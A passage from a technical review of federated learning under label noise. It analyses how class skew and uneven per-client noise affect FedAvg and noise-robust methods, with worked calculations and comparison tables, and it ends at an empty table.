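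Relabeling helps more when noisy clients remain in the average, because it also removes wrong labels that would otherwise keep influencing the model. That probably explains why it added 13 points for Tam and colleagues when 30% of clients had entirely wrong labels. *FedSIR* (2026), which also relabels data at noisy clients, fell from 84.5% to 80.0% accuracy without relabeling at a 90% noise rate. Leaving out its special aggregation step slightly improved accuracy at low noise rates and reduced it at high ones. Similarly, excluding noisy clients helped Morafah and colleagues only above a certain noise rate.

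Relabeling can also add errors to clean data. In *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony*, a noise-aware version of FedAvg did better than label correction when only a quarter of the clients were noisy, because the correction introduced a few wrong labels at clean clients.

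## What changes when clients also hold different classes?

Other clients can outweigh a noisy client's mistakes if they hold the same classes. But if the noisy client holds most of the examples of a class, the shared model learns that class almost entirely from that client's labels.

### The noise rate within a class

The noise rate within class $i$ is the fraction of all examples of that class, across clients, that have a wrong label. It is an average of the clients' noise rates for the class, weighted by each client's share of the class:

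$$\varepsilon(i) = \sum_k s_k(i)\,\bigl(1 - T_k(i,i)\bigr), \qquad s_k(i) = \frac{n_k\,\pi_k(i)}{\sum_m n_m\,\pi_m(i)}$$

If client $k$ mislabels all classes equally often, $1 - T_k(i,i)$ is simply its overall noise rate $\varepsilon_k$.

Suppose ten clients hold 1,000 images each, and each of ten classes has 1,000 images in total. One client mislabels 70% of its images and the other nine mislabel 10%, so 16% of all labels are wrong. If the noisy client holds 900 of the 1,000 dog images, the noise rate for dogs is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 64\%$. The other classes are cleaner than average because the noisy client holds only 100 of their images combined. The next table compares this split with an IID one (own calculation).

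| | IID | Noisy client holds 90% of the dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rate for dogs | 16% | 64% |
| Noise rate for every other class, on average | 16% | 10.7% |
| Symmetric noise: dogs labeled "dog" | 84% | 36% |
| Symmetric noise: dogs with the most common wrong label | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Pair-flip noise: dogs labeled "dog" | 84% | 36% |
| Pair-flip noise: dogs labeled "wolf" | 16% | 64% |

Under symmetric noise, "dog" is still five times as common as any other label for a dog, so a model that learns the most common label classifies dogs correctly. Under pair-flip noise, the same model classifies every dog as a wolf. If all classes are equally common, this lowers accuracy by ten points, even though only 16% of the labels are wrong. The most common label for dogs changes from "dog" to "wolf" once the noisy client holds more than two thirds of the dogs (own calculation).

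The calculation treats the data as pooled, but in FedAvg the noisy client has only a tenth of the weight. The other nine clients each have about eleven dogs, mostly labeled correctly. Their updates could help the model recognize dogs, or they could make it even less likely to predict that class because so few of their examples are dogs.

Class skew can concentrate noise in this way only if clients' noise rates differ. If every client mislabels 16% of each class, every class has 16% noise however it is divided. The rates also have to differ a lot. Liang and colleagues compared a fixed noise rate of 40% with rates from 30% to 50%, so no class could exceed 50% noise. With three classes per client, an average of three clients hold each class, and the noise rate of a class with three clients would typically be within about 3 points of 40% (own calculation). Concentration in particular classes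 therefore explains little of the 16- and 18-point losses they found on CIFAR-10.

### Symmetric noise becomes the harder kind

Class skew also makes noise more harmful when every client has the same noise rate. Liang and colleagues tested this by raising the globalized noise rate in steps of ten points for each way of dividing CIFAR-10 among ten clients. The table shows FedAvg's accuracy in percent.

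| Noise rate | IID, symmetric | IID, pair-flip | Three classes, symmetric | Three classes, pair-flip | Dirichlet 0.1, symmetric | Dirichlet 0.1, pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.8 | 90.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| 10% | 85.9 | 86.2 | 59.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 65.3 |
| 20% | 80.7 | 80.0 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 50.6 | 54.9 |
| 30% | 73.9 | 70.2 | 40.6 | 49.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 |
| 40% | 65.0 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 44.1 | 30.4 | 42.0 |
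| 50% | 53.5 | 44.3 | 26.3 | 39.4 | 24.3 | 37.3 |
| 60% | 39.9 | 31.1 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 32.0 |

Pair-flip noise is harder than symmetric noise at rates of 20% and above when data is IID, as in centralized training. But when clients hold different classes, symmetric noise is harder at every rate, and the gap grows from about 4 points at 10% noise to about 14 at 60%. This reversal also appears on MNIST and under localized noise.

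Skew and noise amplify each other, most clearly on MNIST. Giving each client only three digit classes lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when the labels were clean, and 10% symmetric noise lowered it by 3.5 points when the data were IID. Together they lowered it by 24.2 points. But with pair-flip noise and Dirichlet skew, accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the IID result at every noise rate.

Liang and colleagues suggest that class imbalance at the clients may explain why symmetric noise becomes harder. But the clients are just as imbalanced in the pair-flip runs, so imbalance would have to affect the two kinds of noise differently, and they did not test how. One could test this explanation by correcting for the imbalance and checking whether the gap between the two kinds of noise shrinks. Jiang and colleagues compared FedAvg with FedNoRo, a method by Wu and colleagues that includes such a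 correction. With Dirichlet skew on CIFAR-10, the gap did not shrink. FedAvg scored 3.4 and 1.1 points lower under symmetric noise than under pair-flip noise, and FedNoRo scored 4.5 and 1.1 points lower. On CIFAR-100, the gap was smaller with FedNoRo, falling from 5.5 points to nothing and from 3.8 points to 1.8. But FedNoRo also changes how noisy clients train and how the server weights them, so the CIFAR-100 result only weakly supports the imbalance explanation.

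The order of operations in the benchmark may also contribute. In the globalized runs, Liang's program corrupts the labels first and then divides the data by class, and the paper's description leaves open whether it divides by the true labels or the corrupted ones. If it uses the corrupted labels, a client assigned "cat", "dog" and "fox" receives images of all ten classes under symmetric noise, and it labels every image of the other seven incorrectly. Under pair-flip noise, it receives wrongly labeled images from at most three other classes. Symmetric noise would then teach each client more false associations. (The earlier estimate that 31% of a client's labels are for classes it doesn't hold assumes a division by true class.)

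But this can't be the whole explanation. Localized noise is added after the data is divided among clients, so no client holds images from outside its assigned classes, yet models still scored 4 to 15 points lower on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise than with pair-flip noise. Part of the reason may be that pair-flip noise can give each image only one wrong label, while symmetric noise can give it any of several. A model already weakened by skew would then have more wrong classes that it might predict.

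Symmetric noise was also harder than pair-flip noise in most other experiments on skewed data, though the gap was smaller. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark divides the data by class before adding noise, at rates that rise from 0 to 40% across clients. FedAvg scored 1 to 6 points lower with symmetric noise in five of six combinations of dataset and class skew. In the sixth, where each client held five shards of CIFAR-10, it scored 6 points lower with pair-flip noise. *Learning Cautiously in Federated Learning with Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used milder Dirichlet skew, and FedAvg did worse with symmetric noise in six of eight comparisons. Neither paper gives scores for both kinds of noise on IID data, so their results can't confirm that the skew causes the difference.

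### The gap between skewed and IID data

Liang and colleagues also measured what fraction of the IID accuracy is lost when classes are skewed. This fraction first grows with the noise rate and then shrinks, so they concluded that the effect of noise on skewed data is not monotonic. The second and fourth columns of the table show this fraction for the split with three classes per client, recomputed from their accuracies. The third column uses only the accuracy above the 10% that random guessing would achieve (own calculation).

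| Noise rate | Symmetric: accuracy lost to skew | Symmetric: above-chance accuracy lost to skew | Pair-flip: accuracy lost to skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 35% | 27% |
| 20% | 39% | 45% | 31% |
| 30% | 45% | 52% | 29% |
| 40% | 49% | 58% | 24% |
| 50% | 51% | 63% | 11% |
| 60% | 48% | 65% | −13% |
| 70% | 41% | 66% | not tested |

For symmetric noise, the difference between the two models shrinks at high noise rates because both approach the accuracy of guessing. The share of above-chance accuracy lost to skew keeps growing, though more slowly. With Dirichlet skew, it rises from 15% with clean labels to 83% at a noise rate of 70%.

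With pair-flip noise, skew does become less harmful at high noise rates, and at 60% the skewed models are more accurate than the IID model. At that rate, the most common label for every class is wrong, so a model that learns its labels well gets more test images wrong. Skew makes the model learn these wrong labels less well. Liang and colleagues say that skew does less harm than it does with clean labels once noise reaches 50%. Their accuracies support this for the three-class split, but for Dirichlet skew only at 60%.

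### The first wrong labels cost the most

Raising symmetric label noise from 0 to 10% lowered accuracy by 5 points on IID data, by 14 with three classes per client and by 18 with Dirichlet skew. Raising it from 50% to 60% lowered accuracy by 14 points on IID data but only 5 or 6 on skewed data. Liang and colleagues describe skewed data as most sensitive to noise when there is little of it, and IID data as most sensitive when there is a lot.

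On skewed data, accuracy falls by a roughly constant proportion as noise increases. With three classes per client, each additional ten points of symmetric noise removed between 17% and 25% of the remaining accuracy (own calculation). The losses in percentage points shrink mainly because there is less accuracy to lose. On IID data, the proportional loss grows from 5% at the first step to 34% at the last. A likely reason is that the model trained on IID data starts with wide margins between the right class and the others, so the first wrong labels change few of its predictions, whereas the model trained on skewed data has narrow margins from the start.

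Based on these sensitivities, Liang and colleagues advise developers to focus on label noise when the noise rate is low and on class skew when it is high. Whether this advice holds depends on how much of the noise a method can remove. The table shows how many points of accuracy completely removing the label noise or the class skew would gain under symmetric noise (own calculation).

| Split | Noise rate | Gain from correcting all labels | Gain from making the data IID |
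|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes per client | 10% | 13.7 | 26.5 |
| Three classes per client | 40% | 40.1 | 31.9 |
| Dirichlet 0.1 | 10% | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| Dirichlet 0.1 | 40% | 48.3 | 34.5 |

Removing the skew completely gains more accuracy than removing the noise completely when the noise rate is 10%, but less when it is 40%, which is the opposite of the advice. The argument behind the advice does hold for a partial fix. With three classes per client, lowering the noise rate by ten percentage points gains 13.7 points of accuracy when the rate is 10%, but only 7.5 when it is 40%.

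### Rare classes and wrong labels look alike

In these experiments the classes are equally common overall, but in medical data healthy cases usually far outnumber malignant ones. Wu and colleagues argue that this imbalance is hard to tell apart from label noise. A model trained mostly on healthy scans learns tumors poorly and has a high loss on them even when the label is right. A hospital that specializes in cancer may therefore appear to have noisy labels just because it has more tumor scans.

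The loss on a wrong label also depends on the kind of mistake. If one hospital mislabels a benign case as healthy and another mislabels one as malignant, the first label has a much lower loss because the model is already biased toward "healthy".

Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability of being healthy to healthy scans and a 50% probability of being healthy to scans with tumors. The average loss at three hospitals is then as follows (own calculation).

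| Hospital | Scans with tumors | Wrong labels | Average loss | Average loss on scans labeled "tumor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer center, all labels correct | 60% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| General hospital, a tenth of healthy scans labeled "tumor" | 10% | 9% | 0.38 | 1.78 |
| General hospital, every tumor labeled "healthy" | 10% | 10% | 0.12 | none |

The cancer center has the highest average loss even though none of its labels are wrong. The third hospital has the most wrong labels but the lowest loss, which is exactly what its loss would be if all its labels were correct. Comparing losses within one class shows that the second hospital has wrong labels, because the loss on its "tumor" labels is more than twice the cancer center's. The third hospital has no "tumor" labels, so it can't be checked this way.

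FedNoRo compares clients class by class for this reason. Wu and colleagues tested it on brain scans showing five kinds of bleeding, which they divided among 20 clients, six of them noisy. When they judged clients by their average loss over all classes, only 57% of the clients flagged as noisy were noisy. Using a separate average for each class raised this to 91%, and two further adjustments raised it to 99%. One of these, logit adjustment, offsets the advantage that frequent classes have in training. Used with the single average, it lowered the figure from 57% to 47%, so correcting for class frequency alone did not help. They did not test a class-balanced version of the data, so the results do not show how many of the original false flags were due to class imbalance.

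The same confusion arises for individual images. Wu and colleagues, in the study with milder Dirichlet skew, show a small, imbalanced client where high loss distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones in a common class but not in a rare one, because both have high losses in the rare class. Kang, Hu and Li, in *FedLID*, likewise object that high loss doesn't distinguish mislabeled examples from hard ones, especially when clients' data differ.

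Clients' models can also disagree about an image when every label is correct. *CalFAT* (2022), a paper on training models to resist manipulated images, proves that if clients have different class proportions but each class looks the same at every client, the correct class probabilities for some images differ between clients. Suppose an image looks equally like a husky and a wolf. At a client where 90% of the husky and wolf images show wolves, the probability that it is a wolf is 90%, and at a client where 10% do, it is 10% (own calculation). The two clients' local models should therefore disagree about the image.

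Conversely, identical labeling habits can produce labels of very different reliability. At both the general hospital and the cancer center from the first section, doctors miss 30% of tumors and report a tumor on 5% of healthy scans. At the general hospital, where 10% of scans contain tumors, 61% of the "tumor" labels and 97% of the "healthy" labels are correct. At the cancer center, where 60% of scans contain tumors, 95% of the "tumor" labels and 68% of the "healthy" labels are correct (own calculation). Peng and colleagues found that their method made the corresponding errors when it ignored differences in class mix between clients, rejecting more correct labels in classes that were common at a client and accepting more wrong ones in classes that were rare there.

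### Which experiments separate skew from noise

An experiment needs IID and skewed data, each with clean and noisy labels, to separate the effects of skew and noise. Liang's globalized runs have all four combinations, so they can show that the two problems amplify each other. But every class has the same noise rate in those runs, so they don't test noise concentrated in particular classes. Liang's localized runs change the spread of noise rates and, with skewed data, also change which wrong labels can occur.

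Jiang and colleagues divided the same crowd-worker labels for CIFAR-10 among clients in several ways. FedAvg scored 88.4% on IID data, 83.4% and 73.0% with increasing Dirichlet skew, and 64.1% with five shards per client. They did not repeat the runs with correct labels, so the decline could come entirely from the skew. In their synthetic runs, changing the division also changes which classes the noisiest clients hold, and therefore the noise rate within each class. The study with milder skew tests two levels of skew at each of two noise levels, but its Dirichlet values of 1 and 0.7 are so close that skew had no consistent effect at either.

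Wu and colleagues instead varied the noise and kept one skewed, imbalanced division of the brain scans. They had no IID runs, so we can't tell from their results whether the skew changes the effect of the noise. But within each of two pairs of their settings, the expected noise rate is the same and its spread across clients differs, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of uneven noise on skewed data. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, over the last ten rounds. We calculated the average noise rates and spreads ourselves, assuming clients of equal size.

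| Noisy clients | Noise rate at noisy clients | Average noise rate | Spread between clients | FedAvg | FedAvg with logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% to 70% | 12% | 24 points | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 30% to 50% | 12% | 19 points | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| 40% | 50% to 70% | 24% | 30 points | 56.8% | 60.5% |
| 60% | 30% to 50% | 24% | 20 points | 56.9% | 61.9% |

At an average noise rate of 12%, results were about 2 points better when the noise was more uneven. At 24%, more uneven noise made no difference to FedAvg, but results with logit adjustment were 1.4 points worse. Clients held different amounts of data, so the true average noise rates may differ somewhat within each pair. Still, more uneven noise did not consistently hurt results on skewed data, at least with this moderate skew and with noise that follows each client's likely mistakes.

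The dog example suggests that a high noise rate should do little harm at a client whose classes are common elsewhere, but a lot at one that holds most of the examples of a class. An experiment could test this by keeping the division of the data and the list of noise rates fixed and changing only which client gets which rate, but none of these studies ran one.

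## How much slower is training, and how much accuracy is lost?

The comparisons so far mostly used accuracy at or near the end of training. Label noise also affects how fast the shared model improves and whether it later gets worse.

### Slower learning at the start

Ke and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 equally among 4 or 15 clients, all of which trained in every round, and gave every client the same noise rate, between 0 and 8%. A client's training loss fell more slowly when more labels were wrong, and they concluded that label noise slows convergence.

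The training loss is a poor measure of speed here, because it measures how well the model fits the noisy labels. Until a model starts to memorize individual labels, its cross-entropy under symmetric noise can't fall below

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}$$

With ten classes, this minimum is zero for clean labels, 0.14 at a noise rate of 2%, and 0.45 at 8% (own calculation). The curves would therefore separate even if all the models learned equally fast.

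The gradient gives a rough estimate of the real slowdown. An untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so at first the gradient pushes only toward the true label, with $1 - \varepsilon C/(C-1)$ of the strength it has with clean labels. With ten classes and plain gradient descent, the first stage of learning should take 1.1 times as many steps at 8% noise, 1.8 times as many at 40% and 9 times as many at 80% (own calculation). Since 8% noise should barely slow learning, much of the difference between the loss curves probably comes from the higher minimum loss.

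The pull weakens linearly as the noise rate rises, so its average over clients depends only on their average noise rate. On IID data, five clean clients and five with 80% noise should initially learn about as fast as ten clients with 40% noise.

### The early peak

In the same experiments, the shared model's test accuracy fell after about 20 rounds, and overfitting was worse when more labels were wrong. Memorization produces the same pattern in centralized training. All clients had the same noise rate, so the result doesn't show what happens when the rates differ.

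Jiang and colleagues saw the peak when clients had equal noise rates and IID data, but did not see it reliably when the rates differed, whether the data were IID or skewed. Two other experiments found a peak under uneven noise. Kim and colleagues made 80% of the clients noisy, with nominal noise levels anywhere from 0 to 100%. The shared model's predictions for the mislabeled training images became more accurate at first and then less so. By the last round, the model gave the wrong label for 72% of these images. Peng and colleagues gave every client 40% wrong labels but a different pattern of mistakes. FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 80.3% over its best ten consecutive rounds and 72.8% over the last ten of 200.

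| Study | Noise at the clients | Data | Early peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Same rate, up to 8% | Equal parts of CIFAR-10 | Yes, in test accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Same rate | IID | Yes, in test accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Different rates | IID and skewed | Not reliably |
| Kim and colleagues | Different rates | IID | Yes, on mislabeled training images |
| Peng and colleagues | Same rate, different mistakes | Skewed | Yes, in test accuracy |

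The third and fourth rows don't necessarily conflict, since memorizing wrong labels for training images need not make a model worse on new ones.

Training may also have been too short for accuracy to decline. In Jiang's main set-up, each client makes only about 60 passes over its data, compared with 250 in 50 rounds of Peng's. Jiang's models might have improved with more training, since halving the batch size from 64 to 32, which doubles the number of training steps, raised FedAvg's score from 73.4% to 79.5% in one setting. But if the runs with equal rates followed the same schedule, short training can't explain why only they had a peak. Peng's result shows that an early peak can still occur when clients differ in the kind of label mistakes they have, but it doesn't show this for differences in the rate.

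### What stopping early could gain

In Peng's experiment, stopping FedAvg at the right moment would have improved accuracy more than most methods designed for noisy labels did. If the server had kept the model from FedAvg's best ten rounds, it would have gained 7.5 points. Of the 14 other methods compared, only FedRG and symmetric cross-entropy, a loss function that limits the influence of implausible labels, finished above that level. Most of the noisy-label methods also peak early. For example, FedEFC, which corrects the loss for estimated noise, fell from 78.1% to 66.1%.

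To find the peak, the server needs some measure of accuracy, but it may not need clean labels. Suppose clients set aside some of their noisy data and report how often the shared model agrees with its labels. If the noise is symmetric and unrelated to the model's own mistakes, a model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with a fraction

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}\,(1-a)$$

of them. With ten classes and an average noise rate of 40%, the 7.5-point decline would appear as a drop of 4.2 points, while chance variation with 5,000 labels is about 0.7 points (own calculation). The formula is linear in the noise rate, so it also holds for the average over IID clients with different rates. It would be less reliable if the model and the labels tended to confuse the same classes.

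The early peak also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Jiang and Peng average accuracy over the last ten rounds, while Kim and colleagues report the best accuracy each run reached. Choosing between such measures changes FedAvg's result in Peng's experiment by more than 7 points. The best accuracy also depends partly on chance, especially when accuracy fluctuates a lot.

### Freezing more parameters at noisier clients

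If memorization is worse at noisier clients, it might help to stop training them earlier than the rest. *FedES* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar method called federated early stopping. In every round, it freezes a larger share of the model's parameters at clients that seem noisier, rather than stopping clients at different times.

After ten rounds of ordinary FedAvg, the method multiplies each parameter by its gradient and treats the largest products as a sign that a parameter is important for learning clean labels. By comparing the distribution of these products at each client with that of the shared model, it gives client $k$ a quality score $q_k$. The scores run from 0 for the worst client to 1 for the best. Each local step is then

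$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, q_k\, M_k \odot \nabla L_k(w)$$

The mask $M_k$ is 1 for the most important fraction $q_k$ of the parameters and 0 for the others. A client with a score of 0.4 updates 40% of its parameters, with steps 0.4 times the usual length. The server also multiplies each client's usual weight by $q_k$.

To first order, an ordinary step lowers the client's training loss by $\eta$ times the sum of all squared gradient entries, while the modified step lowers it by only $\eta q_k$ times the sum over the unfrozen entries. Noisy clients therefore fit all their labels more slowly, including the correct ones. The worst-scoring client gets a score of exactly zero, so it never trains and has no weight, even if most of its labels are correct.

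Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of the method on class-skewed CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and an average of about 31% symmetric noise.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.8% |
| Discarding clients with estimated quality below 0.5 | 67.9% |
| Quality-based weights only | 74.3% |
| Freezing only | 76.2% |
| Freezing and quality-based weights | 85.7% |

Freezing alone gained 17 points. All the scores are the best accuracy in each run, so FedAvg already benefits from stopping at its best round, and freezing must do more than avoid a late decline. The table can't show whether the clients need different treatment. Testing that would require a run in which every client freezes the same share of parameters and shortens its steps by the same factor.

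### Each round draws a different amount of noise

With partial participation, the share of wrong labels changes from round to round if noise rates differ between clients. When 100 equally large clients have noise rates rising evenly from 0 to 80% and ten train per round, the average noise rate in a round varies around 40% with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. In a run of 120 rounds, the cleanest round would typically have about 22% wrong labels and the noisiest about 58%. If every client has a noise rate of 40%, so does every round. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points for other cases (own calculation).

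| Clients per round, out of 100 | Rates from 0 to 40% | Rates from 0 to 80% | 40 clients wholly mislabeled, 60 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 14.8 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Class skew makes the noise rate within a class vary more from round to round. With five shards per client, as in one of Jiang's partitions, a round includes about five shards of each class. If client noise rates range from 0 to 80%, the noise rate of a class then varies by more than 10 points between rounds (own calculation).

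These fluctuations could hide a small decline after an early peak. Their effect on final accuracy is harder to predict, because the model carries over what it learned in earlier rounds. Over ten rounds, the average noise rate varies by only 2.2 points (own calculation). Jiang and colleagues list the effect of the participation rate as an open problem. Hu and colleagues found that federated training was more sensitive to corrupted inputs when only a quarter of the clients took part. A similar test with wrong labels would have to include runs with the same noise rate for every client, to separate the effect of the varying noise from the other effects of training fewer clients at a time.

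### Final accuracy at two amounts of noise

Jiang's benchmark has the widest set of results for noise rates that differ between clients. In each round, ten of its 100 clients train for five local epochs. Training runs for 120 rounds on images and 60 on text. The text dataset, AGNews, has 120,000 news texts in four classes. The table gives FedAvg's F1 score in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of the examples assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's examples that the model finds). In the mixed setting, half of the clients have symmetric noise and half have pair-flip noise.

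| Data | Split | Symmetric, 0 to 40% | Symmetric, 0 to 80% | Pair-flip, 0 to 40% | Mixed, 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet 1.0 (mild skew) | 73.4 | 54.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet 0.5 | 62.7 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 shards per client (strong skew) | 60.1 | 38.7 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet 1.0 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet 0.5 | 39.6 | 26.1 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
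| CIFAR-100 | 20 shards per client | 32.3 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| AGNews | Dirichlet 1.0 | 63.1 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 59.5 |

Doubling the highest noise rate lowered accuracy by 18 to 21 points on CIFAR-10, 12 to 14 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on the news texts. This mainly measures the harm from more noise. The average noise rate rises from 20% to 40% and the spread between clients also doubles, from 12 to 23 points, so these results don't isolate the effect of the uneven distribution. Comparing them with a run that has 40% noise at every client would.

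The mixed setting is a better test of unevenness, because it varies the kind of noise between clients but not the range of rates. FedAvg's score there was higher than the average of its scores for the two pure kinds in five of the seven rows, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and lower in the other two, by 1.0 and 1.8 points. Assuming that both halves of the clients have similar noise rates, mixing the kinds of noise did not consistently lower the score.

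The tables for synthetic noise have no results for clean labels, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost to noise in total. Extrapolating from the two noise levels doesn't help much, because the estimate depends on the assumed trend. For CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet value of 0.5, a straight line through the two scores gives 81% for clean labels, while a constant proportional loss gives 88% (own calculation). The small loss on the news texts is particularly hard to interpret. An F1 of 63% is low for only four classes, so something other than noise, perhaps the short training, may have limited the model.

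Zeng and colleagues isolated the effect of the amount of noise more cleanly. They drew the noise rates of 20 clients from a bell curve and moved its center from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing its width. They cut off the curve at 0 and 1, so the average noise rates were about 31% and 50%, with a spread of 19 to 20 percentage points in both cases (own calculation). The table gives FedAvg's best accuracy in percent.

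| Data | Split | Noise | Average 31% | Average 50% | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | Symmetric | 78.3 | 55.6 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | Asymmetric | 81.6 | 50.3 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Skewed | Symmetric | 58.8 | 32.6 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Skewed | Asymmetric | 63.1 | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | Symmetric | 46.2 | 30.9 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | Asymmetric | 53.0 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
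| CIFAR-100 | Skewed | Symmetric | 42.1 | 25.8 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Skewed | Asymmetric | 51.7 | 33.0 | 18.7 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 1.6 points for each extra point of noise. Asymmetric noise reduced accuracy less than symmetric noise at the lower average noise rate but caused larger losses as the average rose. This is plausible because at an average of 50%, about half of the clients have rates above 50%, where labels from a single wrong class can outnumber the correct labels.

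The first row can be roughly compared with results for evenly spread noise. In Liang's experiments on IID data, FedAvg scored 73.9% when every client had 30% symmetric noise and 53.5% when every client had 50%. Zeng's accuracies are slightly higher, even though noise levels differ widely between clients. Unevenness therefore seems unlikely to reduce accuracy much, but the comparison could miss a small loss because the networks and numbers of clients differ and Zeng's figures are from the best round.

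### Comparing federated and centralized training

Some of the lost accuracy is due to federated training itself. Kim and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-100 labels with uneven noise rates, then trained on the same data both centrally and split evenly among 50 clients. In four settings with increasing symmetric noise, ordinary centralized training reached 50.6%, 46.3%, 43.0% and 32.9% accuracy, while FedAvg reached 43.0%, 36.7%, 34.5% and 25.5%.

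The difference stays between 7 and 10 points and doesn't grow steadily with the noise, though it was 4 points with asymmetric noise. Part of it would probably exist with clean labels too. These results don't indicate that wrong labels hurt federated training much more than centralized training, whereas Hu and colleagues found that corrupted inputs did. But the clients here had IID data, and in Hu's experiments class skew was the main factor that amplified the harm.

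Of the four methods for noisy labels tested both in one place and across clients, three lost more accuracy than ordinary training did when training was federated. DivideMix, which trains two networks and treats suspicious examples as unlabeled, scored 69.1% in one place and 54.5% across clients in the first setting, and its advantage over ordinary training shrank from 18 points to 11. The exception was Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other. It scored slightly higher across clients than in one place in the four settings with symmetric noise, and 11 points higher with asymmetric noise.

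### Do noise-handling methods beat plain FedAvg?

The next table compares FedAvg with the best noise-handling method in each of Jiang's settings with symmetric noise. It leaves out methods that only change how the server averages the models. Besides Co-teaching, DivideMix and symmetric cross-entropy, the winners are:

- FedLSR, which regularizes local training
- FedELC, which corrects labels at clients that seem noisy
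- FedNoRo

| Data and split | Noise rates | FedAvg | Best noise-handling method | Gain in points | Methods ahead of FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 40% | 73.4 | FedELC, 74.8 | 1.4 | 2 of 11 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 80% | 54.2 | Symmetric cross-entropy, 67.7 | 13.5 | 9 of 11 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 0 to 40% | 62.7 | FedELC, 71.6 | 8.9 | 4 of 11 |
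| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 0 to 80% | 44.5 | FedELC, 57.7 | 13.2 | 8 of 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 shards | 0 to 40% | 60.1 | Co-teaching, 64.8 | 4.7 | 2 of 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 shards | 0 to 80% | 38.7 | FedLSR, 56.1 | 17.5 | 10 of 11 |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 40% | 40.1 | Co-teaching, 46.8 | 6.7 | 4 of 11 |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 80% | 27.2 | FedELC, 32.9 | 5.7 | 6 of 11 |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 0.5 | 0 to 40% | 39.6 | Co-teaching, 46.3 | 6.7 | 3 of 11 |
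| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 0.5 | 0 to 80% | 26.1 | FedELC, 32.1 | 6.0 | 6 of 11 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 shards | 0 to 40% | 32.3 | Co-teaching, 40.0 | 7.7 | 5 of 11 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 shards | 0 to 80% | 20.5 | DivideMix, 28.7 | 8.2 | 6 of 11 |
| AGNews, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 40% | 63.1 | Symmetric cross-entropy, 65.4 | 2.3 | 3 of 8 |
| AGNews, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 80% | 58.8 | FedNoRo, 59.8 | 1.0 | 2 of 8 |

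On CIFAR-10, most methods did worse than plain FedAvg at the lower noise rates and better at the higher ones. Even the best method at the higher rates scored lower than FedAvg did at the lower rates. The table also somewhat overstates the gains, because it shows the best method for each setting, which a developer without clean test data couldn't identify. FedLSR, the best method with five shards per client, never exceeded 6% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

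Some of the gain at low noise rates is probably unrelated to noise. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* uses the same CIFAR-10 set-up with a Dirichlet value of 0.5 and reports precision and recall separately.

| Method | Precision, 0 to 40% | Recall, 0 to 40% | Precision, 0 to 80% | Recall, 0 to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.1 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 45.3 |
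| FedNoRo | 71.0 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| FedELC | 73.0 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| MaskedOptim | 73.4 | 71.3 | 64.8 | 61.7 |

At the lower rates, the three noise-handling methods improved recall by about 8 points but precision by at most 1.3. We would expect high precision with low recall if FedAvg assigns too many images to a few classes and misses many from the rest. All three methods adjust for unequal class proportions, which should correct this problem. At the higher rates, precision also rose by 10 to 15 points, so there the methods seem to reduce the effect of the wrong labels themselves.

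Ordinary training choices, such as batch size, can affect accuracy as much as the method does. With mild skew and noise rates up to 40%, FedAvg scored 79.5% with a batch size of 32, higher than any method scored with a batch size of 64. When all methods used the smaller batches, Co-teaching, the best of them, beat FedAvg by only 0.2 points.

The November 2026 results of Peng and colleagues show larger gains, in runs long enough for FedAvg to decline.

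| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
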